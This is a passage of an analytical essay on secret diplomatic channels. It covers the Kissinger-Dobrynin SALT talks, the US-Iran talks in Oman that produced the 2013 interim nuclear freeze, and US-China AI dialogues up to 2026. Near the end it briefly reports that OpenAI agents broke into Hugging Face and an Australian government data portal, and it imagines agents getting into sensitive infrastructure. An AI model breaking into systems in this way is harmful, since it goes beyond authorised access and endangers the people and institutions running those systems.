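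Kissinger expected a quick settlement, but Dobrynin spent much of the next two months in Moscow, where the leadership was occupied with a party congress. The two governments also still disagreed about the order of negotiations. In a note, the Soviets called a freeze acceptable in principle but proposed discussing its details after the ABM agreement. Kissinger wrote a different version in the margin, according to the Office of the Historian. The dispute continued through several texts.

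| Text or statement | When the offensive freeze would be settled |
|---|---|
| Soviet note, early 1971 | Details "will be discussed after" an ABM agreement |
| Kissinger's marginal rewording | Discussion of the details "will be concluded simultaneously" with the ABM agreement |
| Joint statement, 20 May 1971 | The governments will agree on "certain measures" together with concluding an ABM agreement |
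| Soviet delegation, late May 1971 | The sides turn to the freeze once they have fully negotiated the ABM agreement, then conclude both together |

The Soviet delegation's position was compatible with the joint statement, because the two sides could finish one agreement months before the other and still conclude them together by signing both on the same day. During those months, however, Congress would have known that an ABM agreement was ready and would have had little reason to keep funding Safeguard. Nixon would then have been negotiating the freeze without his main bargaining chip.

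Kissinger saw the problem, and on 12 May he asked Dobrynin to replace the word "discussed" in the draft letter with "elaborated" or "worked on". Dobrynin said going back to Moscow would take another two weeks, and offered instead to accept an oral note recording the American understanding. Kissinger advised Nixon to agree, and Nixon did so unhappily. The point that mattered most to the Americans thus depended on Dobrynin's assurance and Kissinger's own notes.

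Dobrynin told Kissinger that in nine years as ambassador he had never before seen his whole government work on each sentence of a negotiation, and he was probably not exaggerating the difficulty. The Politburo had checked every word while the Americans had relied on one overworked official, so it is not surprising that the wording left room for the Soviet reading.

### When the two channels collided

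The secrecy had already nearly wrecked the agreement. At a dinner in Vienna on 4 May, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, told Smith that Moscow might combine an ABM agreement with restraint on offensive missiles. He then talked to Smith for five hours on a boat trip. Smith thought this was a new Soviet proposal and reported it to Washington, but it was close to the one Kissinger had made to Dobrynin in January.

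Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on the morning of 11 May. According to the transcript in the Office of the Historian's *155. Editorial Note*, Smith was waiting for instructions on how to reply to Semenov. Kissinger could not tell Smith that what Semenov had said was not the Soviet position, "because no one knows I have talked with you". If Kissinger did nothing, the American government would formally answer an offer that its own president had made and Moscow had not yet answered. He warned Dobrynin that Nixon would think the Soviets were trying to go around him.

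Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make a proposal and suggested that Smith had misunderstood him. But his explanations were hard to reconcile. He said at one point that Semenov had been told in Moscow not to talk, and at another that the Soviet delegation knew nothing about the secret discussions. A similar incident had occurred in December 1970, when Semenov annoyed Kissinger by letting Smith know about confidential contacts over a possible summit.

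It is unclear whether Semenov was careless, seeking a reaction or acting on instructions. Nixon and Kissinger suspected that the Soviets used Vienna to try out ideas that Kissinger had already rejected. The arrangement made this easy because Smith couldn't tell which ideas Kissinger had rejected. Even if the Soviets meant no harm, two American negotiators were discussing the same subject with the same government, and of the two, only Kissinger knew it.

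Nixon and Kissinger then had to tell their own officials. Kissinger informed Smith early on 19 May, the day before the announcement, and Nixon told Rogers shortly afterwards. They had chosen this order so that Smith could not warn Rogers. Nixon now cited a vague remark he had made to Rogers in February, about "writing a letter or something", as proof that he had consulted him. That afternoon the rest of the delegation briefed Nixon at the White House on the state of the talks, and he did not tell them about the breakthrough he would announce the next day.

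On 20 May Nixon read the joint statement on television. Within days the Soviet delegation had given its own interpretation of the agreed order, and the formal talks stalled again. The two governments needed almost another year to finish.

### The question of submarines

They also disagreed about what the freeze covered. Submarine missiles could reach the other country just as land-based ones could, and the Soviet Union was building missile submarines quickly. In January 1971 Kissinger had proposed a freeze on land-based missiles and said the United States would make a proposal on submarines later. Burr describes this as a commitment to leave submarine missiles out of the freeze. The joint statement referred only to "certain measures" on offensive weapons.

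When Kissinger briefed Smith on 19 May, Smith pointed out, according to his memoir, *Doubletalk* (1980), that the freeze seemed to apply only to land-based missiles. Kissinger told Nixon that Smith had reacted very positively and that such details were for the delegations to settle. When the delegations met in Helsinki in July, they could not agree on whether the deal included submarines.

Early in 1972 Dobrynin described three possibilities to Kissinger: no limit on submarines, a limit on their number, or a limit on the total number of missiles, which each side could divide between land and sea. Kissinger passed these on to Smith in *230. Backchannel Message* and asked for his reaction. On 15 February, according to the Office of the Historian's *232. Editorial Note*, Dobrynin said that a new American submarine programme had made agreement harder, because a freeze could now look to Moscow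 like a way of stopping Soviet construction while the United States prepared to build. The programme gave the Soviet military a new argument against the wider freeze that the Americans had spent a year seeking.

At the end of March, with the Moscow summit less than two months away, Smith was still asking the White House about Soviet interpretations of its position. In Kissinger and Smith (1972), *Smith's Backchannel re President's Press Conference and SLBMs*, Kissinger tells Smith that the Soviet view is wrong and that he wants the submarine question settled in Helsinki. Kissinger travelled secretly to Moscow in April to rescue the agreement and was still settling details after Nixon arrived there in May.

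The final limits allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missiles on 62 modern submarines, and the United States up to 710 on 44. Each side had to retire older missiles to reach its maximum. A year and a half after the first offer, the negotiators were still working out which submarines counted toward the limits. According to the Office of the Historian, American officials prepared a fallback in case the whole agreement came to depend on 60 old launchers on 20 Soviet diesel submarines.

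Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty had no time limit and restricted each side to two ABM sites. The Interim Agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of land-based launchers for five years and capped the number on submarines. Both limits applied to launchers, which satellites could count. The agreement did not limit MIRVs, and both countries carried on with the parts of the arms race it left unrestricted. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of briefing notes defending the agreements, explains that MIRVs would roughly double the number of warheads on the main American land-based missiles, from about 1,100 to 2,100, while launcher numbers stayed the same.

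### Smith's complaint and Kissinger's answer

Smith objected to the secrecy and doubted that it had achieved much. Kissinger told the press that the Soviets had finally accepted a link between offensive and defensive limits. Smith replied in his memoir that they had insisted on such a link from the beginning and had only partly abandoned it in late 1970. If he is right, Kissinger's breakthrough mostly regained what the United States had recently lost. Smith and other supporters of arms control also thought that the White House could not master the details of SALT while running the rest of foreign policy, and had therefore missed chances, especially to limit MIRVs.

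Dobrynin had seen a similar weakness at the time. In a cable of 14 February 1971, he reported that Kissinger was nervous about discussing details for fear of being "caught flat-footed" without expert advice.

Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, rejects the idea that he worked without experts. He writes that an arms control committee of officials met more than fifty times in Nixon's first term and produced the options he took to Dobrynin. He estimates that ordinary negotiators handled at least 90 per cent of SALT, and says he stepped in only to break deadlocks. He also says that the lack of an agreed record never caused a misunderstanding, and quotes Dobrynin's memoirs in support.

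The two men may well have agreed about what they had said to each other, but this is a weak defence because their governments disagreed for months about what it meant. Kissinger's point about experts is stronger, though it doesn't fully answer Smith. The committee could tell Kissinger in general what a freeze should cover, but it could not warn him that "certain measures" in Dobrynin's draft left out submarines, because its members did not know the draft existed. Smith spotted the problem on the day he heard about the deal.

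Kissinger has a better argument for why the channel was necessary. The formal talks had been deadlocked for over a year, American agencies disagreed among themselves, and leaks were frequent. Only someone close to Nixon could have offered the January compromise and made it credible. Semenov's conversations with Smith are only weak evidence that the delegations in Vienna might have reached the same bargain on their own, because the two men spoke four months after Kissinger had proposed it.

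However, none of this required Nixon and Kissinger to hide the channel's discussions from Smith. Kissinger privately sent him Dobrynin's thoughts on submarines in 1972, which showed that Kissinger could consult his chief negotiator and still keep the channel secret. Their reasons for excluding Smith had as much to do with politics in Washington as with the Soviet Union. Nixon distrusted Smith and feared leaks, but he was also determined to get the credit himself rather than let it go to Smith or the State Department. He suspected that Kissinger, in turn, was driven largely by his rivalry with Rogers.

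Richard Moss's *Nixon's Back Channel to Moscow* (2017), the most thorough archival study, draws on the Nixon tapes and the joint collection. It concludes that the channel improved relations in the short term but that Nixon and Kissinger's methods were a poor foundation for lasting policy. The ABM Treaty is a partial exception, because it remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002, but the judgement fits the channel itself better. Kissinger admits that the channel worked best while the rest of the government did not know about it. Once officials realised that he would step in to break deadlocks, they took extreme positions and left him to make the concessions and take the blame. By early 1973, he writes, the channel was breaking down, much as Wanis-St. John's theory of diminishing returns would predict.

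## The secret talks between the United States and Iran in Oman, 2012 to 2013

By March 2013, Barack Obama's administration had included two members of its official nuclear team in its secret talks with Iran, and the lead negotiator joined that autumn. Nixon and Kissinger, by contrast, had hidden their channel from their own arms negotiator. In November the talks with Iran led to a six-month freeze on the most worrying parts of its nuclear programme, with daily access for inspectors. This is the only one of the four historical cases in which rivals agreed on both a temporary halt and inspections to check it, since neither the 1958 moratorium nor the 1963 treaty had inspectors.

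The main American account is *The Back Channel* (2019), the memoir of William Burns, who led the American team from 2013. He published it with an archive of nearly 100 declassified cables, memos and emails from his career. Ali Akbar Salehi, Iran's foreign minister when the contacts began, gave the most detailed Iranian account in a newspaper interview in August 2015. Salehi had reason to stress his own part in a success, and the two sides' versions differ on some important points.

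The dispute was about uranium enrichment. Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is U-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and centrifuges enrich uranium by removing the others. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with up to 5 per cent U-235, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Uranium at 20 per cent has lost about 135 of the 139 unwanted atoms for each atom of U-235, so most of the enrichment needed for a weapon is done. Iran had a growing stock of 20 per cent uranium, which it said was for a research reactor in Tehran.

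The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China had been negotiating with Iran as a group, usually called the P5+1. In January 2011 the Iranian delegation demanded that the group recognise Iran's right to enrich uranium and drop all sanctions before any talks on the nuclear programme, and the official negotiations soon stalled.

### Why Oman was acceptable to both sides

Oman is a Gulf monarchy with close ties to Washington, but its then ruler, Sultan Qaboos, kept his distance from his neighbours' quarrels. He had supported Egypt's peace with Israel in 1979 when the rest of the region opposed it, as Burns (2020) recalled in *The Death of a Temperate Leader in an Intemperate Region*. He also got on with Tehran. Asked why Iran had chosen Oman as mediator, Salehi first cited the two countries' "very good relations", according to a translation by MEMRI, which monitors Middle Eastern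 media.

Qaboos had also shown that he could get results with Iran. In 2009 Iran arrested three American hikers near the Iraqi border, and he and his envoy Salem Ismaily arranged their release, essentially by paying their bail. According to Eizenstat, in *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal*, this convinced John Kerry, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and later the White House that Qaboos had influence in Tehran. Kerry met Ismaily, ostensibly about the hikers, but spent much of the conversation on nuclear mediation. The hikers' case gave the Americans a cover story and a way to test Oman as a go-between before trusting it with anything larger.

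The Iranians were harder to convince. Iran Times (2016) reports that Salehi said the first approach came through an Omani businessman, and that he wanted more than a middleman's word before he took the idea to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to Informed Comment (2015), Salehi did not at first take one handwritten note seriously. Khamenei eventually agreed, on condition that the negotiators discussed only the nuclear issue and aimed for quick, concrete results. These conditions fixed much of the agenda before anyone met, and they let Khamenei easily end the contact by saying that the results had not come.

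### What the July 2012 meeting tested

In early July 2012, Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, the White House adviser on Iran, went to Muscat, the Omani capital. Sullivan was then an aide to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, and later dealt with China on AI as national security adviser. He took a commercial flight from Paris, according to Obama Presidency Oral History's *Oman*. The meeting tested whether Iran would send officials to talk privately with Americans, and whether they would discuss practical limits. Sullivan's questions included what level of enrichment Iran would accept, which facilities it would close and how anyone would verify this, according to The World's *Things That Go Boom* (2019).

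The Iranians came, but they insisted that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave them the right to enrich uranium. The Americans replied that Iran could import enriched uranium but had no right to produce its own. Sullivan reported this to Clinton in a yurt in Mongolia, using guarded language because the yurt was not secure. She decided to continue the talks, although success looked unlikely.

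The meeting produced no agreement, but it gave the Americans good evidence that Iran's demand was firm. Iran had made the same demand in public for years, but a government may be prepared to drop a public position in private. To get this evidence, the Americans had only needed to send a small team to Muscat.

Iranian officials have suggested that Washington made a concession before the talks. MEMRI concluded from their interviews that the talks began in 2011, and only after the United States had met an Iranian demand, presumably about enrichment. If so, it is unclear why the July meeting failed over enrichment. Perhaps an intermediary had made the American position sound softer than it was. The two sides also disagree about who attended. Salehi says Burns was at the first meeting, but according to the American accounts he did not join until 2013.

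### A new offer and a new president

Over the following months the Obama administration changed its position on enrichment. Obama thought bombing would set the programme back three years at most and drive it underground. The other five powers already favoured allowing limited enrichment. According to Eizenstat, Vice President Joe Biden saw a choice between bombing Iran, accepting it as a future nuclear power, and accepting limited enrichment through diplomacy.

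Burns, by then deputy secretary of state, took this new position to Muscat in early March 2013. He and Sullivan flew from Washington, while Talwar and Robert Einhorn, a State Department arms control adviser, came directly from a round of the official talks in Kazakhstan, as Al-Monitor later reported. Burns told the Iranian delegation that the United States could accept some enrichment if Iran took serious steps to show that its programme was peaceful.

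Ali Asghar Khaji, the deputy foreign minister who led the Iranian side, reacted harshly. He objected to American talk of carrots and sticks ("Iranians are not donkeys!") and wanted formal recognition of a right to enrich, which would have meant that Washington could not withhold it. Burns refused. He later said the Iranian diplomats were very cautious at this stage and, he thought, had authority only to explore (Burns 2016, in *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations*).

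In June 2013 Hassan Rouhani won the Iranian presidency on a promise to repair relations with the outside world. He apparently knew nothing about the channel until Salehi briefed him after the election. According to RFE/RL, Salehi said that Rouhani "couldn't believe it". Eizenstat writes that the early talks convinced Rouhani that the Americans were serious, but if Salehi is right, they can only have done so after the election, when Rouhani learned of them.

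Burns thought it helped that the Americans had approached Iran while the hardliner Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was still president, because Khamenei was then less likely to suspect them of exploiting a more moderate successor. Obama and Rouhani exchanged letters in early August, according to Al-Monitor (2013), and Rouhani quietly asked Qaboos to restart the talks.

| Round | American position on enrichment | Iranian negotiators | Result |
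|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | None in Iran | Officials under Ahmadinejad | Deadlock over the right to enrich |
| March 2013 | Limited enrichment possible, under strict conditions | Khaji's team, with authority only to explore | First discussion of concrete policy |
| September and October 2013 | Limited enrichment possible, under strict conditions | Deputies of Rouhani's foreign minister, Javad Zarif | A draft interim agreement |

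Burns gives sanctions much of the credit. In *The Secret Talks That Led to the Negotiations With Iran* (Burns, 2015), he said that by early 2013 Iran's oil exports and the value of its currency had both fallen by half. But that pressure and the new American offer were already in place in March, and the talks only moved quickly once Iran had negotiators who could bargain. Sanctions probably also helped bring those negotiators to Muscat, since Rouhani persuaded Khamenei that without relief the unrest of 2009 might return.

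### From a secret draft to a public agreement

In September Burns met Abbas Araghchi and Majid Ravanchi, Zarif's deputies, in Muscat. They talked in English and quickly agreed to work in two stages, beginning with an interim freeze. The Iranians wanted all $18 billion of their frozen oil revenue, but the Americans would release no more than $4 billion. The final figure was $4.2 billion. The Iranians doubted that Obama could promise sanctions relief when Congress controlled much of it. Burns assured them that the United States would keep to an agreement "scrupulously".

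Wendy Sherman, who led the American delegation in the official talks, joined the channel in New York later that month. In October she and Burns returned to Muscat and had a draft within two days. Sherman could now negotiate for the United States in both sets of talks without undercutting a colleague the way Smith nearly had in Vienna.

The Americans worked hard to keep the talks secret. Burns sometimes travelled on military aircraft and used hotel side entrances and service lifts, according to Dawn's *The invisible man* (2014). Even so, the Israelis may have noticed early. Dennis Ross, a former Middle East adviser to Obama, remembered that someone asked him how a secret trip to Oman had gone soon after it took place. In a fragment in Obama Presidency Oral History, he says that the Israelis had a presence in Oman and that he "lost that debate", apparently about whether to tell them. Obama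 told the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, about the talks on 30 September, according to Wall, who quotes the *Times of Israel*.

Sherman proposed merging the channel with the official talks once there was a draft, and the Iranians agreed. She then told the other five powers about the channel and about the American decision to accept limited enrichment. They were annoyed that Washington had left them out but accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation.

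France was the most critical when the ministers met in Geneva from 7 to 10 November. Its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, said publicly that he would not accept a fool's bargain. He objected that the draft did too little about Iran's 20 per cent uranium and about the unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons. The ministers tightened the text but left without an agreement. The changes upset Zarif, who told Kerry, by then secretary of state, that he doubted Tehran would accept them. Burns later spoke only of "tactical differences" with the European partners, which seems too mild for a dispute that prevented a deal at that meeting.

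The negotiators returned on 20 November. Iran made concessions on Arak, and the two sides agreed on wording about enrichment. The agreement mentions Iran's right to "nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" under the NPT and, separately, a future "mutually defined enrichment programme". This wording let Rouhani's government tell Iranians that the powers had accepted enrichment, while the Obama administration could tell Congress that it had recognised no right to enrich. Early on 24 November, when the ministers had gathered to approve the text, an Iranian official called to ask for more changes. The powers refused and Iran gave way, according to The Forward's *How Great Satan and Axis of Evil Made Nice*.

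The draft survived partly because the other powers already supported the most difficult American concession, on enrichment. France's objections concerned particular facilities and stocks, so the negotiators could address them without abandoning the plan. The other powers also saw the text while they could still change it. If Burns and Araghchi had presented a finished agreement, Fabius would have had to accept it or block it.

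Israel and the Gulf states were not at the Geneva talks and had no such opportunity. Netanyahu called the agreement a "historic mistake". Nawaf Obaid, an adviser to the Saudi royal family, said that Washington had lied to its allies and hidden things from them, and that he objected more to how the deal was done than to its contents. An earlier briefing might have satisfied Obaid, but probably not Netanyahu, who opposed any enrichment in Iran and could have used the warning to mobilise Congress before there was a draft to defend.

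### The terms of the freeze

E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) is only four pages long, and the parties describe every step in it as voluntary.

| Subject | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Duration | Six months, renewable by mutual consent; a final settlement to follow, if possible within a year |
| New enrichment | No higher than 5 per cent, at existing sites only |
| Existing 20 per cent uranium | Half turned into oxide for reactor fuel and the rest diluted to 5 per cent or less, with no equipment for reversing the conversion to oxide |
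| Centrifuges | No additional machines at the Natanz plant; at Fordow, 12 of the 16 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) to stay idle |
| Arak reactor | No start-up, no fuel or heavy water on site, and no installation of the remaining components |
| Inspections | Daily access to Natanz and Fordow for the International Atomic Energy Agency, and managed access to centrifuge workshops, uranium mines and mills |
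| Sanctions | No further cuts in Iran's oil sales; access to the $4.2 billion; suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and the car industry; no new nuclear sanctions from the United Nations or European Union |

The inspections covered the enrichment plants and the rest of the supply chain, from the mines to the stores of finished centrifuges. Burns explained that this gave inspectors a better chance of noticing if Iran diverted material to a secret site.

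Iran could keep enriching uranium to 5 per cent and continue its existing research under safeguards, much as weapons laboratories had kept working during the test moratorium. The American promise to impose no new nuclear sanctions also had a gap, because it bound the administration only in ways "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". Congress had made no such promise, and a bipartisan group of senators soon pushed for new sanctions that would have broken the agreement.

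### Why a short freeze was easier to agree

Burns thought the two sides could not have gone straight to a comprehensive agreement because they trusted each other so little. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a government gains 1 point a month while both sides comply and loses 2 points a month if the other side cheats. If it must commit for ten years with no way out, it should agree only if it thinks the chance that the other side will comply is greater than two in three. Suppose instead that the agreement comes up for renewal every six months, and that inspectors will find any cheating before the first renewal. The government would then lose at most 12 points if the other side cheats, but would still gain 120 over ten years if it complies. It should therefore agree if it thinks the chance of compliance is greater than one in eleven.

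The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on how quickly the inspectors find cheating. If they needed two years, the possible loss would rise to 48 points and the government would need odds of about two in seven.

Most of the steps were also easy to undo. Iran could restart its idle centrifuges, and the powers could restore the suspended sanctions. But each side made one concession that it could not simply take back. Iran would have had to enrich the diluted uranium again, and the powers could not recover the money they had released.

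The freeze also eased time pressure. Without it, Iran's uranium stockpile and the damage from sanctions would both have grown during the negotiations, and each side would have had reason to suspect the other of stalling. It let the parties postpone the hardest subjects, including how many centrifuges Iran would keep and for how long.

Critics feared that Iran would use the six months to cheat, and that modest relief would cause the whole sanctions regime to start collapsing. Burns said in 2016 that neither had happened. A temporary freeze can still let negotiators put off a decision, and they missed their first two deadlines for a final settlement. They extended the freeze each time, so the delays did less harm than they would have if Iran had still been adding centrifuges.

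### The 2015 agreement and the American withdrawal

Iran and the six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015. It capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for 15 years. The Obama administration aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Salehi and the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, who had each studied or worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, settled many of the technical details. According to MEMRI, Salehi said that he asked for Moniz to join the talks and that the Americans agreed within hours.

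Obama did not submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, which would have needed a two-thirds majority. In September 2015, 58 senators, including every Republican, voted to advance a resolution rejecting it, two short of the 60 needed. Burns said the following year that it would make no sense for a new president to walk away. Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits a year later.

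The breadth of support for the agreement seems to have mattered more than the secrecy of the talks, as with Oslo and Northern Ireland. The channel had excluded Congress and the allies who later lobbied Congress, but by 2018 the agreement had been public for almost three years, and most Republicans objected to its contents, such as the limits that expired and the enrichment it allowed. The test ban treaty and the ABM Treaty also owed much to private contacts, yet the Senate approved the first by a wide margin and the second by 88 votes to 2. Obama may have had no way to win over many Republicans, in which case his choice was between a fragile agreement and none.

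The withdrawal also made later talks harder. Fortune (2025) expected Iran to ask to keep enriching uranium to at least 20 per cent, four times the limit it had accepted in 2013. Sullivan argued in NPR's *Former national security adviser on the nuclear talks between the US and Iran* (2026) that the withdrawal made Iran avoid direct talks. In June 2025 Israel went to war with Iran between rounds of negotiation, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. American and Iranian negotiators were back in Oman in February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Iran and US set for talks in Oman over nuclear program* (2026). By June the two governments had the terms of a new deal, and Israel's national security minister had already said "Trump's agreement does not bind us", according to NPR's interview with Sherman (2026).

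## American and Chinese contacts on AI, 2019 to 2026

American and Chinese experts have met privately to talk about AI since at least 2019. Their governments began discussing it in 2023, stopped after the US presidency changed hands, and resumed in 2026. They have discussed nuclear weapons, hacking, accidents and export controls, but there is no public evidence that either government has asked the other whether it would slow AI development.

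### The unofficial dialogues

In 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing started one of the first series of meetings, on AI and national security. In a 2024 report, Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety, counted eight AI dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022 that were either unofficial or included both officials and outside experts. Most participants are academics, retired officers or former officials, and most groups publish little. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, joined several meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, she says that people talk more candidly when they do not have to reach a consensus that will be made public.

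Some groups do issue statements. In March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. The statement was not binding, but it addressed self-improving AI, which is one of the main reasons American company leaders now give for slowing down. Neither government has mentioned self-improving AI in its public accounts of the official talks.

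Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023, the Financial Times reported in January 2024. Company staff could explain how a laboratory tests a model before training a larger one, which few American officials could have done at the time. But they could not commit their employers, let alone the American government, to anything.

It is harder to establish whether ideas from these meetings reach official talks. Sarah Beran was the top China official on Joe Biden's National Security Council when Beijing cut off military talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. She told KPBS that the American side had used Track Two meetings to float ideas about resuming the talks, including at what level and on what topics, and had then negotiated through formal channels. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume military contacts when they met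 at Woodside, California, in November 2023.

Beran's example concerns military communication, not AI. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents reached an understanding that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has joined dialogues on military AI, said this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" in Track Two.

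Both were judging work they had taken part in. Beran is also the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several of these dialogues. Her account is still fairly good evidence, because she was in government at the time and describes what officials did with the ideas. Shanahan's claim is harder to accept as it stands. The United States, Britain and France had publicly committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022, so American negotiators did not need the Track Two dialogues to come up with the idea. The dialogues may have helped persuade the Chinese side, but only Chinese officials could confirm that.

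Track Two talks also need someone in government to listen. During the test ban talks, Khrushchev mistook a discussion among scientists for an official American position. Officials now seem more likely to give such talks too little weight, since some participants say the Trump administration is less interested in them than its predecessors were. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), who takes part in a dialogue on economics and AI, said that the dialogues help each side understand the other's red lines and likely reactions, but cannot make up for a lack of leadership by governments.

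### From Woodside to Lima

At Woodside the two presidents also held their countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. They authorised a follow-up diplomatic effort, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024.

Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was quickly disappointed. The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, the American rules that limit China's access to advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, who had opened the secret talks with Iran in Oman and was by then Biden's national security adviser, thought Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they cared less than Americans did about building AI that could match humans at any intellectual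 task, so the risk of losing control of it seemed remote to them.

In Saunders's terms, the delegations had not agreed on what the problem was. The Americans had come to discuss a technology that might escape human control, whereas the Chinese wanted to discuss a rival that was holding back Chinese industry. Beijing sees export controls as a slowdown that Washington already imposes on China alone, so it will probably interpret a proposal for mutual restraint as a request to slow down further. The timing did not help either, since the Americans were less than six months from an election and could not promise that the next president would continue the talks.

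Biden and Xi reached the understanding on nuclear weapons that November, when they met in Lima shortly after Donald Trump had won the election. The Los Angeles Times calls it an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but Shanahan spoke only of the decision to use them, which would allow AI to help analyse warnings of an attack, for example. Neither version required inspectors or required the United States to give up anything it had planned to do.

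Sullivan called the understanding "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He advised Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but found them much less inclined to regulate AI and not particularly interested.

### Mythos and the May summit

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company kept it from general release. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm about the model in both capitals led the two sides to discuss quietly, before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, whether to revive the idea of an emergency channel for AI. On the Sunday before the visit, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted to use the leaders' meeting "to open up a conversation", and that nobody had yet decided what the channel would look like or how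 formal it would be.

The official gave up much of a sounding's usual deniability by speaking to reporters. But the risk was small, because Biden and Xi had discussed a similar channel three years earlier, and a Chinese refusal to take an emergency call would have embarrassed Beijing more than Washington. Asking whether China would delay its next large training run would have been much riskier, especially as Aalok Mehta of CSIS saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

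The strength of Mythos also seems to have given Beijing more reason both to talk about accidents and to fear an agreement that would lock in the American lead. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". Leaders of China's top laboratories were already saying that they lacked computing power, and some said they might never catch up. Shanahan heard Chinese participants in Track Two say that AI was too important not to discuss, even though their country had not reached parity.

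Remler was suspicious of what China might do with its position, and doubted that Chinese officials were as ignorant of the risks or as uninterested in the most advanced AI as they claimed. According to the Los Angeles Times, in earlier talks on joining the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity, China said it was behind and obtained easier terms that the United States later regretted. That history will make American officials wary of any deal that requires more of the country that is ahead.

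### How trade officials took over the subject

In the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models (training their own systems on the stronger models' answers) and threatened sanctions. Beijing accused Washington of using a Cold War playbook to hold Chinese AI down.

The two governments discussed AI at trade consultations on the weekend before the summit. Xinhua's summary, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, terms diplomats often use for polite disagreement. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman described the session as the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Taiwanese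 news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session and agreed to set up a channel for major incidents and to meet again before the end of the year. If so, the two trade negotiators had settled the main points several days before their presidents announced them.

Using Bessent and He made sense because they already met regularly, had access to their leaders, and could add AI to an existing agenda without the publicity of a new negotiation. In Geneva, by contrast, the two governments' delegations had met only to discuss AI, so everyone could judge the meeting a success or failure on that basis.

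Because Bessent and He also bargain over tariffs and investment, either of them could trade cooperation on AI safety for a concession elsewhere. Chinese officials had turned the conversation to chips in Geneva even though those talks were not tied to trade negotiations. The trade channel also puts economic officials in charge of discussing AI. Kissinger's experience with submarines suggests that they should show each draft to technical staff before agreeing to it.

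### One agreement in two versions

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises it, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) compares it with the Chinese foreign ministry's version.

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
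| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which it says both sides agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Emergencies | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The main disagreement was over the name. In *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (赵, 2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said on 26 September that China valued the American position and respected the American wording. The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing and that the parties could discuss it further and "seek consensus", which suggests that the Chinese government did not think they had agreed on the name.

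This did no harm at the time, because everyone knew that the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Most researchers, however, use the term for systems far more capable than any human. If the two governments negotiated limits on "super intelligence", one could think it had agreed to limit today's models while the other thought it had agreed to limit systems that do not yet exist. The word "small" caused Dean and Kuznetsov more trouble.

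Both texts also leave the most practical questions open. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By September, OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, imagined agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. He thought it unclear how either government would then assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

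The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished deliberate attacks that use AI from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research.

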